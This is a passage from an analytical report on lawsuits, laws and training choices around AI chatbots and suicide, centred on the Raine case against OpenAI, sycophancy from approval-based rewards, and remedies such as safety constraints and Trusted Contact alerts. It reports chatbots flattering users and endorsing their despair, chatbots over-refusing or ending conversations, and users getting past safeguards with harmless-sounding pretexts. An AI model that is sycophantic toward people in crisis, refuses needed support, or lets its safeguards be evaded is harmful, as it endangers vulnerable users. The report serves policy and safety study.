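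OpenAI also relies on its terms of use. The NBC News report *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* (2025) describes the rules that OpenAI accuses Adam of breaking. Users under 18 need permission from a parent or guardian, and nobody may use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm or bypass its safeguards. Under the terms, people also use ChatGPT at their own risk and shouldn't rely on it as their only source of information. On this basis, OpenAI attributes the harm at least partly to misuse, including "unforeseeable use".

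Adam's parents accept that he got past ChatGPT's warnings by giving harmless-sounding reasons for his questions, but they say this was easy. His doing so supports OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT had safeguards and that Adam worked around them, but also the family's claim that the safeguards were too weak for a product that teenagers use.

The argument that his use was unforeseeable is much less convincing. A month earlier, OpenAI had published its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, so it could foresee that someone would use ChatGPT this way. It must also have considered that users might deliberately get around the safeguards, because its terms prohibit doing so. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

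OpenAI also states in the filing that GPT-4o passed thorough mental health testing before release. This contradicts the family's account of a rushed launch, and OpenAI's internal test records should show who is right.

OpenAI objects in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted selected parts of Adam's conversations without enough context. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal and reported in December that the family wanted only a selected portion to remain sealed. The objection is fair, since lawyers choose excerpts that help their clients, but OpenAI's count of referrals is also a selection from the same conversations.

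### From training to a death

The plaintiffs argue that the company trained its model on approval or engagement, that this changed the model, that the changed model gave unsafe replies, and that those replies contributed to a death. In Adam Raine's case, the evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

| Link | Documented or admitted | Alleged | Disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
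| Training rewarded approval or engagement | OpenAI admits that its late April 2025 update added a reward based on thumbs ratings | OpenAI designed GPT-4o from the start to maximise engagement | How earlier versions used approval, and whether engagement was ever a reward |
| Training changed the model | OpenAI admits that the April update was sycophantic and believes the new reward contributed | GPT-4o was already sycophantic when Adam used it | How much of any earlier sycophancy came from users' approval |
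| The model gave unsafe replies | The complaint reproduces excerpts, and OpenAI admits that safeguards can weaken in long conversations | ChatGPT endorsed Adam's hopelessness, gave him dangerous information and discouraged him from telling his parents | What the excerpts mean in context, and how far Adam got around the safeguards |
| The replies contributed to a death | Adam died in April 2025, and his suicidal thoughts predated his use of ChatGPT | ChatGPT's replies were a cause of his death | OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused it |

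OpenAI began releasing the well-known GPT-4o update on April 24, 13 days after Adam died. The update can't have affected the replies he received unless he was in a small test before the release, and nothing suggests that he was. In paragraph 87, the family quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but OpenAI was describing that later update.

The version Adam used may still have been sycophantic. The family describes it as flattering, and OpenAI may have used approval in other ways before April. But the update, which is the best-documented case of approval training going wrong, is not evidence about his conversations. OpenAI also withdrew it within days, so it could have affected only a small part of any other plaintiff's use.

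There is better evidence that OpenAI knew caution could lower users' approval. In October 2025, Altman wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns. He acknowledged that this made it less useful and enjoyable for many users without such problems, and promised a version that behaved more like what people had liked about GPT-4o. The family quotes the post in paragraph 153 as proof that OpenAI still puts engagement first, though Altman denied in the same post that the aim was to maximise usage. He was describing a real conflict between what most users like and what protects a few of them, but he did not say how OpenAI trains its models.

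The litigation could eventually produce much better evidence about the first two links, because plaintiffs can demand internal documents. Experts could then give two models that differ only in whether their training rewarded approval the same saved conversation, cut off just before an unsafe reply, and have each model continue it many times.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model trained on approval gave an unsafe reply in 12% of these attempts and the other model in 3%. The share of unsafe replies attributable to approval training would be

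(12 − 3) / 12 = 75%

so any one of them would probably not have occurred without it. If the second model gave unsafe replies in 8% of attempts, the share would be only a third, and the reply would more likely than not have occurred anyway. The dividing line is a doubling of the rate. American courts sometimes use the same reasoning when they decide whether a chemical caused someone's illness.

Nobody could run a comparable experiment to test the last link, between a reply and a death. Research on media coverage makes it plausible that unsafe messages contribute to some suicides, but it concerns populations, and a court has to decide about one person's death.

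In paragraph 150, the family cites Altman's estimate that about 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide and still die. He seems to have based this on the global suicide rate and ChatGPT's share of the world's population. According to the World Health Organization, more than 720,000 people die by suicide each year, or about 14,000 a week, and roughly a tenth of the world's population was using ChatGPT, which gives about 1,400 deaths a week. An estimate calculated this way would be the same whether ChatGPT had helped these people, harmed them or made no difference, so it isn't evidence of ChatGPT's effect on them.

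### The November 2025 suits and their coordination

On November 6, 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more lawsuits against OpenAI in California on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide, according to Fortune (2025). The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. As in Raine's case, they also allege that the company cut safety testing short. Axios' *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health* (2025) attributes that claim to reporting by the Wall Street Journal.

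The cases are civil suits for damages, although the claims include assisted suicide and involuntary manslaughter. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) explains that four of the plaintiffs rely on negligence per se, a doctrine under which breaking a law meant to protect people can serve as evidence of carelessness. All four cite California's law against aiding or encouraging suicide, and one also cites the state's manslaughter law.

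The lawyers behind the seven suits asked to coordinate them with Raine's. Coordination lets one judge handle the shared questions, such as what OpenAI must disclose about GPT-4o, while each case is still decided on its own facts. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) granted the request on February 3, 2026, creating Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431 (JCCP 5431).

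News reports give different counts of the coordinated cases, which may reflect different stages of the process. The order lists 12 cases, eight named in the petition and four whose plaintiffs gave notice before the hearing. Judge Stephen Murphy left out a thirteenth because the court had not received proper notice of it. In March, Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the Judicial Council, which makes policy for California's courts, had agreed to coordinate an initial batch of 10.

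OpenAI supported coordination, but the Raine family and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another case, opposed it. The order paused all 12 cases until a new judge took over, and barred further proceedings on whether the complaints were legally adequate. Raine's case was the oldest and a delay would hurt it most, which may be why the family objected.

OpenAI said in February that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more cases, and asked the public to reserve judgment because early filings often leave out important circumstances. In October, lawyers filed four more private suits in San Francisco. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026) that conversations with ChatGPT had led Mathias to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer. If ChatGPT wrote that, it presented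 a painful future as certain, which safe messaging guidelines warn against. So far, only the family's account supports the claim.

Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a related wrongful death suit over ChatGPT's alleged role in two deaths. OpenAI had argued that a similar case in state court should go first. Seeborg ruled only on where and when the claims could proceed, not on whether they were true. State and federal judges may therefore reach different conclusions about the same product.

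On December 1, 2026, KQED described the families in San Francisco as still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

### The states' lawsuits

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Oregon filed a separate suit the same year. The eight October suits share lawyers and long identical passages, but each is in its own state's courts, so judges could disagree about them.

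Bernard and Hendrix (2026) write in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. The states' examples include failing to discourage suicide, giving dangerous medical advice and encouraging delusions. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

The states cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and make them dependent. Paragraphs 86 and 87 of Raine's complaint contain a similar allegation, but Raine's family needs to connect ChatGPT's design to Adam's death. A state that accuses a company of deceiving consumers can focus on what the company told the public and what it knew, and may not have to prove that ChatGPT contributed to any particular death.

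That makes the state suits easier to win in one respect, but a victory would reveal less about whether training led to harm, because OpenAI could have overstated ChatGPT's safety even if training on user approval played no part in its failures. The suits could still make training records public, because a state would want to know whether OpenAI's staff had linked user approval to unsafe replies.

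### Product, speech and causation

Product liability law was written for things like cars and medicines. If ChatGPT is a product, OpenAI can be liable for a defect even if it was careful. If it is a service, the plaintiffs generally have to prove carelessness. OpenAI's court filings call it a "software-based service". As National Law Review notes, earlier rulings on social media differ. One California judge treated Facebook as more like a service, while a federal judge considered each feature separately. The second approach would suit these cases, because a court could treat memory or a reward for approval as a design feature without deciding whether ChatGPT as a whole is a product or a service.

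Plaintiffs who allege a defective design often have to show that a safer alternative was feasible. This is difficult with language models because nobody programs their individual replies, and developers can't fully explain why a model produced particular words. But developers choose which signals to reward and how heavily to weight them, so a plaintiff could propose the same model with less weight on user approval as the safer alternative. To be persuasive, the plaintiff would need evidence that this version gives safer replies in a crisis. Meta's experiments suggest that changing the weight can at least change a model's behaviour.

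OpenAI could raise two defenses that don't depend on what ChatGPT did to anyone. One is the First Amendment argument that Conway declined to accept in Garcia's case. The plaintiffs try to avoid it by challenging the product's design rather than the ideas it expressed. That distinction is harder to maintain for a sycophantic reply than for a feature such as memory, because the reply does harm through its words.

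In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI invoked Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from many claims over content that other people provide. The law fits a forum, where users write the posts, much better than it fits ChatGPT, which composes its own replies. OpenAI could argue that those replies depend on text from the user and from the training data. Courts have not settled how the law applies to AI.

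Causation may be the hardest question for a jury. California law generally asks whether something was a substantial factor in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one, but not necessarily the only one. OpenAI's evidence that Adam had earlier suicidal thoughts therefore doesn't rule out that ChatGPT contributed to his death, since unsafe replies are most likely to affect people already at risk. But the evidence does make it harder to say what would have happened if the replies had been safe. A jury can also divide responsibility among several parties, so it could accept OpenAI's claim that other people failed to respond and still find the company partly responsible.

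In paragraph 90, the family calls Adam's death the inevitable result of OpenAI's decision to put market dominance ahead of safety. They don't need such a strong claim to win. No suicide is inevitable, and calling one inevitable conflicts with the guidelines they accuse ChatGPT of ignoring. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT did not cause the death can mislead in the opposite direction if readers take it to mean ChatGPT made no difference.

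The plaintiffs also don't have to prove every link in the chain from training to a death. Suppose a juror thinks each of the four links is 80% likely, given the ones before it. The chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so the juror should consider the chain more likely false than true. But a family could still win by showing that ChatGPT was unsafe and that its replies were a substantial factor in a death, even if nobody learned why it wrote them. A verdict for either side would therefore not settle whether training on approval was to blame or whether such training is safe.

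## Ways to keep approval from overriding safety

A developer can change how approval affects its chatbot without waiting for a verdict. It can start with the ratings, then change how the reward uses them, who grades the replies, and when anyone checks how the user is doing. Other safeguards work outside training, and state laws now require some of them.

### Leaving out crisis ratings

The simplest remedy is to delete ratings from crisis conversations before training, or to give them less weight. The developer needs a classifier to find those conversations, and any classifier will miss some of them and mistakenly flag some that don't involve a crisis.

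Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of a million rated conversations involve a crisis. The classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 900 crisis conversations and 9,990 ordinary ones, so only about one flag in 12 is correct. The false flags hardly matter here, because the developer loses only 1% of its ordinary ratings.

The 100 missed conversations matter more, and they probably aren't typical. A classifier is most likely to miss people who only hint at their distress, like the person who had lost their job. A safety grader is also more likely to overlook a sentence of agreement in such a conversation. Training could then reward agreement where no safety check penalizes it, much as filtering sometimes led to subtler harm in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

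Deleting the ratings isn't enough if a reward model still predicts approval in crisis conversations. The model may have learned from millions of ordinary ratings that people like agreement, so it may give a high score to a reply that agrees with someone's despair. The developer also has to reduce wᵤ, the weight on approval, in flagged conversations. In the earlier example, the subtle affirming reply gained 0.2wᵤ for approval and lost 0.1wₛ for safety, so it won when the weights were equal. If the developer cuts wᵤ to a tenth of wₛ, the gain falls to 0.02wₛ, which is less than the 0.1wₛ loss, and the safe reply wins.

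If a developer discarded only the positive ratings of unsafe replies, it would keep useful complaints about cold referrals, but it would need a reliable way to identify unsafe replies. OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose in their posts on suicide and self-harm whether they treat ratings from these conversations differently.

### Making safety a condition

In a weighted sum, enough approval can always make up for a loss of safety. A constraint prevents this by letting approval choose only among replies that meet a clinical standard:

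choose the reply with the highest U among those with S ≥ c

Here c is the lowest acceptable safety score. The table applies both methods to the three replies to the person who had lost their job. The scores are invented, and the weights are equal.

| Reply | Safety (S) | Approval (U) | Weighted sum | Passes if c = 0.95? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a hotline number | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | No |
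| Agreement with the hopelessness | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 | No |
| Listening, a direct question and help | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Yes |

The reply that agrees with the user scores highest under the weighted sum, but the constraint rules it out. If the grader checked only the media guidelines, the refusal would pass too, but users would still prefer the reply that listens. Approval ratings can also help improve the passing reply. For instance, they could show whether to give the crisis number in the first line or after acknowledging the job loss.

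The result depends on the threshold and the grader. If the developer sets c at 0.85, the agreeing reply passes and ranks first. If the grader doesn't notice the harmful sentence, no threshold helps.

The constraint also has to apply to crisis conversations separately. If they make up 1 in 1,000 conversations, a model could fail every one and still pass 99.9% of the time overall.

In practice, a developer might approximate the constraint with a penalty for falling short:

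R = U − λ · max(0, c − S)

The training procedure raises λ, the weight on the penalty for falling short of the safety standard, until failing replies become rare. The agreeing reply falls 0.05 short of the standard and gets 0.2 more approval than the safe reply, so λ would have to be greater than 4 (0.2 / 0.05) for the safe reply to score higher overall. This still trades approval against safety, but the developer doesn't have to guess the right weight in advance.

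Anthropic has described a trade-off between pushing back on users and keeping them comfortable. It trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to push back more, found in testing that this could feel excessive to users, and reduced the tendency in Claude Opus 4.5. It then had both models continue older conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic, and Haiku corrected course in 37% of them, compared with 10% for Opus.

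However, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time on a similar test with conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles. A company may therefore be able to make a model gentler in general without making it less safe in a crisis. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic didn't select the sycophancy conversations for bad replies, and some may have contained nothing to correct.

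### Clinicians as graders

All these remedies depend on someone defining a good reply. For its October 2025 retraining, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to ideal and undesired behaviour, had outside experts review them, and used them to train the model and measure the result. More than 170 clinicians contributed.

The table shows what OpenAI and Anthropic have reported about suicide and self-harm, and who did the grading.

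| Change | Result | Who graded |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's retraining, October 2025 | 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations | Clinicians working with OpenAI |
| The same retraining | 91% of replies met OpenAI's standard, up from 77% for the August version of GPT-5 | OpenAI's automated grader |
| The same retraining with other new safeguards | 65% fewer replies that fell short in real use | OpenAI's own estimate |
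| Anthropic's move from Claude Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 | Appropriate handling of multi-turn tests rose from 56% to 86% | Anthropic's own test |
| The same move | Recovery partway through older conversations rose from 36% to 91% | Anthropic's own test |
| OpenAI's context updates, May 2026 | Safe responses improved by 50% within long conversations and 39% across separate ones | OpenAI's own tests |

The clinicians' 52% figure for the October retraining comes from 630 answers or comparisons and depends least on software. But its baseline is an older model, GPT-4o, so it includes any improvement already made between GPT-4o and GPT-5. In the automated grader's comparison of two versions of GPT-5, the share of replies that fell short dropped from 23% to 9%, a 61% reduction.

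Disagreement among the clinicians would usually make a real difference between two models harder to detect rather than create a false one, unless the clinicians knew which model wrote each reply. OpenAI doesn't specify whether they knew.

The content-policy scores in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) imply smaller improvements from the same retraining, with failures falling by 47% on self-harm intent and 44% on self-harm instructions. The measured improvement therefore depends partly on the standard, and OpenAI set all of these standards itself. Saltz and Leibowicz report broad agreement at a March 2026 workshop, which included staff from AI companies, that it isn't enough for companies to measure their own systems against their own rubrics.

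Developers can also grade whole conversations. Anthropic's multi-turn tests check whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing, and whether it shares or refuses too much. But if a single score is used as the reward for 30 replies in training, it gives little information about which reply caused the problem. A grader could help by marking where the conversation went wrong.

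The May 2026 updates include the short safety notes that ChatGPT carries from one conversation to the next. OpenAI doesn't specify whether its 50% improvement is relative or in percentage points. A relative improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, which would leave very different numbers of people with unsafe replies. In OpenAI's own evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is a concern because a wrong note about someone's suicidal thoughts could affect later conversations.

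Improvements can also disappear in newer models. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, released in 2026, had regressed somewhat in discussions of suicide and self-harm, and fixed most of the problem by changing the system prompt on claude.ai. Anthropic says the prompt also improved how the later Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. Changing a system prompt is quick, but other companies' apps built on the same model don't automatically include it.

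### Asking people later

A developer could ask users how they are doing days or weeks after a conversation, and reward the kinds of reply that preceded reports of doing well. Of all the remedies, this comes closest to measuring people's settled interests. The company posts discussed here don't indicate that any company has tried it for crisis conversations, and it would be difficult to do.

Many people won't answer a follow-up survey, and those who do aren't typical. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one style of reply keeps people talking to the chatbot, and 500 of 1,000 users are doing well two weeks later. A second style encourages people to turn to friends, and 600 of 1,000 are doing well. One in five users answers the survey, except among the 600 who recovered with their friends' help. Most of them have stopped using the app, and only one in ten answers. The first style gets 100 good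 reports out of 200, or 50%. The second gets 60 out of 140, or 43%, so it looks worse even though it helped more people. Anyone who has come to serious harm may not answer at all.

It is also hard to tell how much a reply affected someone's wellbeing over two weeks, because wellbeing also depends on health, money, relationships, treatment and much else. Randomly assigning people to one of two reply styles would mostly solve this problem. A company would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, about half the effect of recovery stories on vulnerable people. A large company could run such a trial, but it would show only which style was better on average. Later wellbeing is therefore more suitable for checking a finished model than for scoring individual replies.

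The company would also have to keep a record that a particular person had been in crisis and contact them about it. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that chatbots lack protections equivalent to US medical privacy law, and that users often don't know how long a company will keep their disclosures or whether it will train on them. Participants at the workshop discussed a trusted third party that could hold sensitive conversations for researchers. Asking for consent would also help, but it would make the sample smaller and less typical.

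### Safeguards outside training

Some safeguards can help even when the model gives a poor reply. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced plans to route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying. Routing helps only after the system has recognised the danger, and by then the weaker model may already have agreed with the user for many messages. OpenAI later reported that it had introduced routing and reminders to take breaks, but gave no separate results for either. A reminder might interrupt a conversation drifting towards despair, but it might also encourage someone to leave before they have found help.

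Anthropic uses a classifier on claude.ai to display a banner with crisis services, through a partner that covers more than 170 countries. According to Anthropic's published protocol on suicidal ideation, the banner can also appear when someone is worried about another person or is writing fiction about suicide. The banner doesn't replace the conversation, in which Claude is meant to remain supportive while directing the user to other people.

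Google is more restrictive, according to a February 2026 comparison of company policies by Saltz and Leibowicz. If a filter rates a message to Gemini as very likely to concern suicide or self-harm, Gemini redirects the user to crisis resources and does not continue the conversation. The comparison gives no measured results for this filter.

Character.AI limited access instead. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25, with a two-hour daily limit in the meantime. This can protect teenagers the company identifies as under 18, but not adults or teenagers it mistakes for adults.

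OpenAI's parental controls can alert a parent or guardian when a linked teenager shows signs of acute distress. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) extends the idea to adults, who can nominate one person in advance. It works in four steps:

1. The nominated person accepts an invitation.
2. If an automated system later detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
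3. Trained staff review the situation, usually aiming to do so in under an hour.
4. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message that explains the general reason and suggests checking in. It contains no details or transcripts of the chat.

This arrangement follows a choice the person made before the crisis, so it largely avoids the objection that a company is overriding their wishes. People who have been suicidal seem to want it. Ursula Whiteside told NPR that participants in focus groups she and her colleagues held in 2026 said they would like to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly (*ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis*, 2026).

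But users first have to know that the feature exists. An NPR producer who created a new account saw no mention of it, and ChatGPT's voice mode initially suggested that she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, doubted that a chatbot could persuade people who believed they were a burden to nominate someone.

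A direct transfer to a trained person would be quicker than messaging a contact, who still has to notice the message and respond. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which a "warm handoff", where one provider personally connects a patient to another, worked better than an electronic referral for adolescents with depression or anxiety. In her interview with Frances, Whiteside proposed that a chatbot connect the user to 988 and keep offering ways to cope while the user talks to the counsellor. She also wants AI companies to help pay for crisis services so that enough counsellors are available. The workshop participants considered the handoff a largely unsolved problem.

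### Legal duties

The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) explains that the state's SB 243 requires companion chatbot operators to have a protocol for referring users to a crisis service when they express suicidal ideation or mention self-harm, and to publish its details. Operators must also tell minors that they are talking to AI and, every three hours, remind them of this and suggest a break. From July 1, 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. The state will publish data from these reports, and people injured by a violation can sue (LegiScan, *CA SB243*).

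The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. It could rise because more users were in crisis, because the classifier became more sensitive, or because one person saw the same banner repeatedly. A company could also meet the duty to refer by displaying a crisis number beside a reply that agrees with the user's hopelessness.

New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, likewise requires crisis referrals and a notice that the user is talking to AI. *State laws on AI therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026) lists 12 companion-chatbot laws in 11 states as of October 25, 2026, and no federal statute. The survey comes from an app maker, but it links to each law's text.

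Newer laws add stronger protections for minors. California's governor signed SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on September 10, 2026. It requires time limits for minors, safety plans, and an alert to parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Companies that fail to act could be liable. OpenAI supported the law. Operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*).

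New York followed on October 28 with a law that bars 12 categories of unsafe chatbot features for minors, including encouragement of self-harm and pretending to be human. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst, told LaCasse that the categories are broad and that it's unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. It would be especially hard to separate validating a teenager's feelings from agreeing with their conclusions.

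The governor also said that chatbots would no longer be able to keep sensitive information about a minor's mental health. If that includes safety notes, it could prevent a chatbot from remembering that a teenager mentioned suicidal thoughts a week earlier.

Gluck also said that California's new law bars emotionally manipulative behaviour and requires safety testing and independent audits. The audits could help regulators address the source of the conflict if auditors can examine how a company uses user approval in training. The referral and alert duties, by contrast, apply only after a company's system has detected a problem.

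### What caution can cost

**False alarms.** The classifier in the invented example was good enough for deleting ratings, but it would be very poor at deciding when to alert someone's family, because 11 of every 12 alerts would be mistaken. If human reviewers rejected 95% of the false alarms and passed 95% of the real cases, they would send 855 justified alerts and about 500 mistaken ones. That is far better, but the mistaken alerts could still upset many families.

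The audit of Ash's conversations showed that real systems also make such errors. Trained staff at OpenAI review every Trusted Contact notification, but the company acknowledges that an alert may not reflect exactly what someone is experiencing. It hasn't published how often alerts are wrong, and it would need to follow up with contacts to find out.

Human review reduces false alarms, but strangers may learn about someone's most private thoughts. OpenAI limits what the contact sees, but this doesn't limit what the reviewers see. An alert to a teenager's parent may bring help from someone who didn't know anything was wrong, or it may make things worse if the parent is part of the problem. Saltz and Leibowicz describe the balance between teenagers' privacy and parents' rights as an open question.

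Laws that depend on age affect adults too, because companies have to check everyone's age to find the minors. New York's lawmakers responded by requiring companies to offer a way to verify age without government identification and to delete the age data afterwards.

A chatbot that ends every risky conversation can't say anything unsafe later in it, but it may leave the person with nobody to talk to. Judd and colleagues found that their test model often failed to acknowledge what people disclosed, even early in conversations. When the opening message mentioned past suicidal ideation, the estimated chance of acknowledgement was 27%. They also cite a meta-analysis of nearly 50 years of research, in which interventions that addressed suicidality directly worked better than those that avoided it. Those interventions were delivered by people rather than chatbots, but the finding gives developers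 little reason to treat silence as the safe option.

Anthropic and OpenAI both try to avoid blanket refusals. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075% of harmless requests about suicide and self-harm, such as questions about prevention research, and responded appropriately to 98.6% of clearly dangerous ones. This shows that a model can tell easy cases apart, but a low refusal rate for researchers doesn't show how well it supports someone in distress. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse the unsafe part of a request and respond carefully to the rest.

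Common Sense Media, a child safety organisation, tested Claude and praised its crisis resources, but found that it often misjudged when to give information, when to listen and when to refer users to other help. The organisation recommended that teenagers not use Claude for emotional support.

The law could also push developers towards refusal. Moen lists six states with laws aimed at AI therapy or mental health chatbots. Illinois can fine a company up to $10,000 per violation for offering AI therapy without a licensed professional. Asking someone whether they are safe isn't obviously therapy, but a cautious company might decide that giving only a hotline number carries less legal risk.

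People who fear an alert may hide their suicidal thoughts or move to a chatbot with fewer safeguards. Whiteside told Frances that some people already share instructions for stopping chatbots from referring them to anyone. None of the research discussed here measures whether alerts make people disclose less.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a safe conversation gives someone who discloses suicidal thoughts a benefit b, and the possibility of an alert adds a further benefit a. If a share q of people stop disclosing because of the alerts, and get no benefit, alerts do more good than harm overall only when

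(1 − q)(a + b) > b, or a/b > q/(1 − q)

If alerts deter one in five people from disclosing, they must increase the benefit for those who still disclose by at least a quarter to avoid a net loss. If they deter half, they must at least double that benefit.

Designers can keep q low by making alerts optional and explaining them in advance, as OpenAI does for adults. Teenagers have no such choice when alerts to parents are mandatory. Companies could estimate the effect of alerts by introducing them in different places at different times and comparing how often users disclose suicidal thoughts before and after. They should also check whether people who stop disclosing have found help elsewhere, since they could otherwise mistake a fall in disclosures for a fall in distress.
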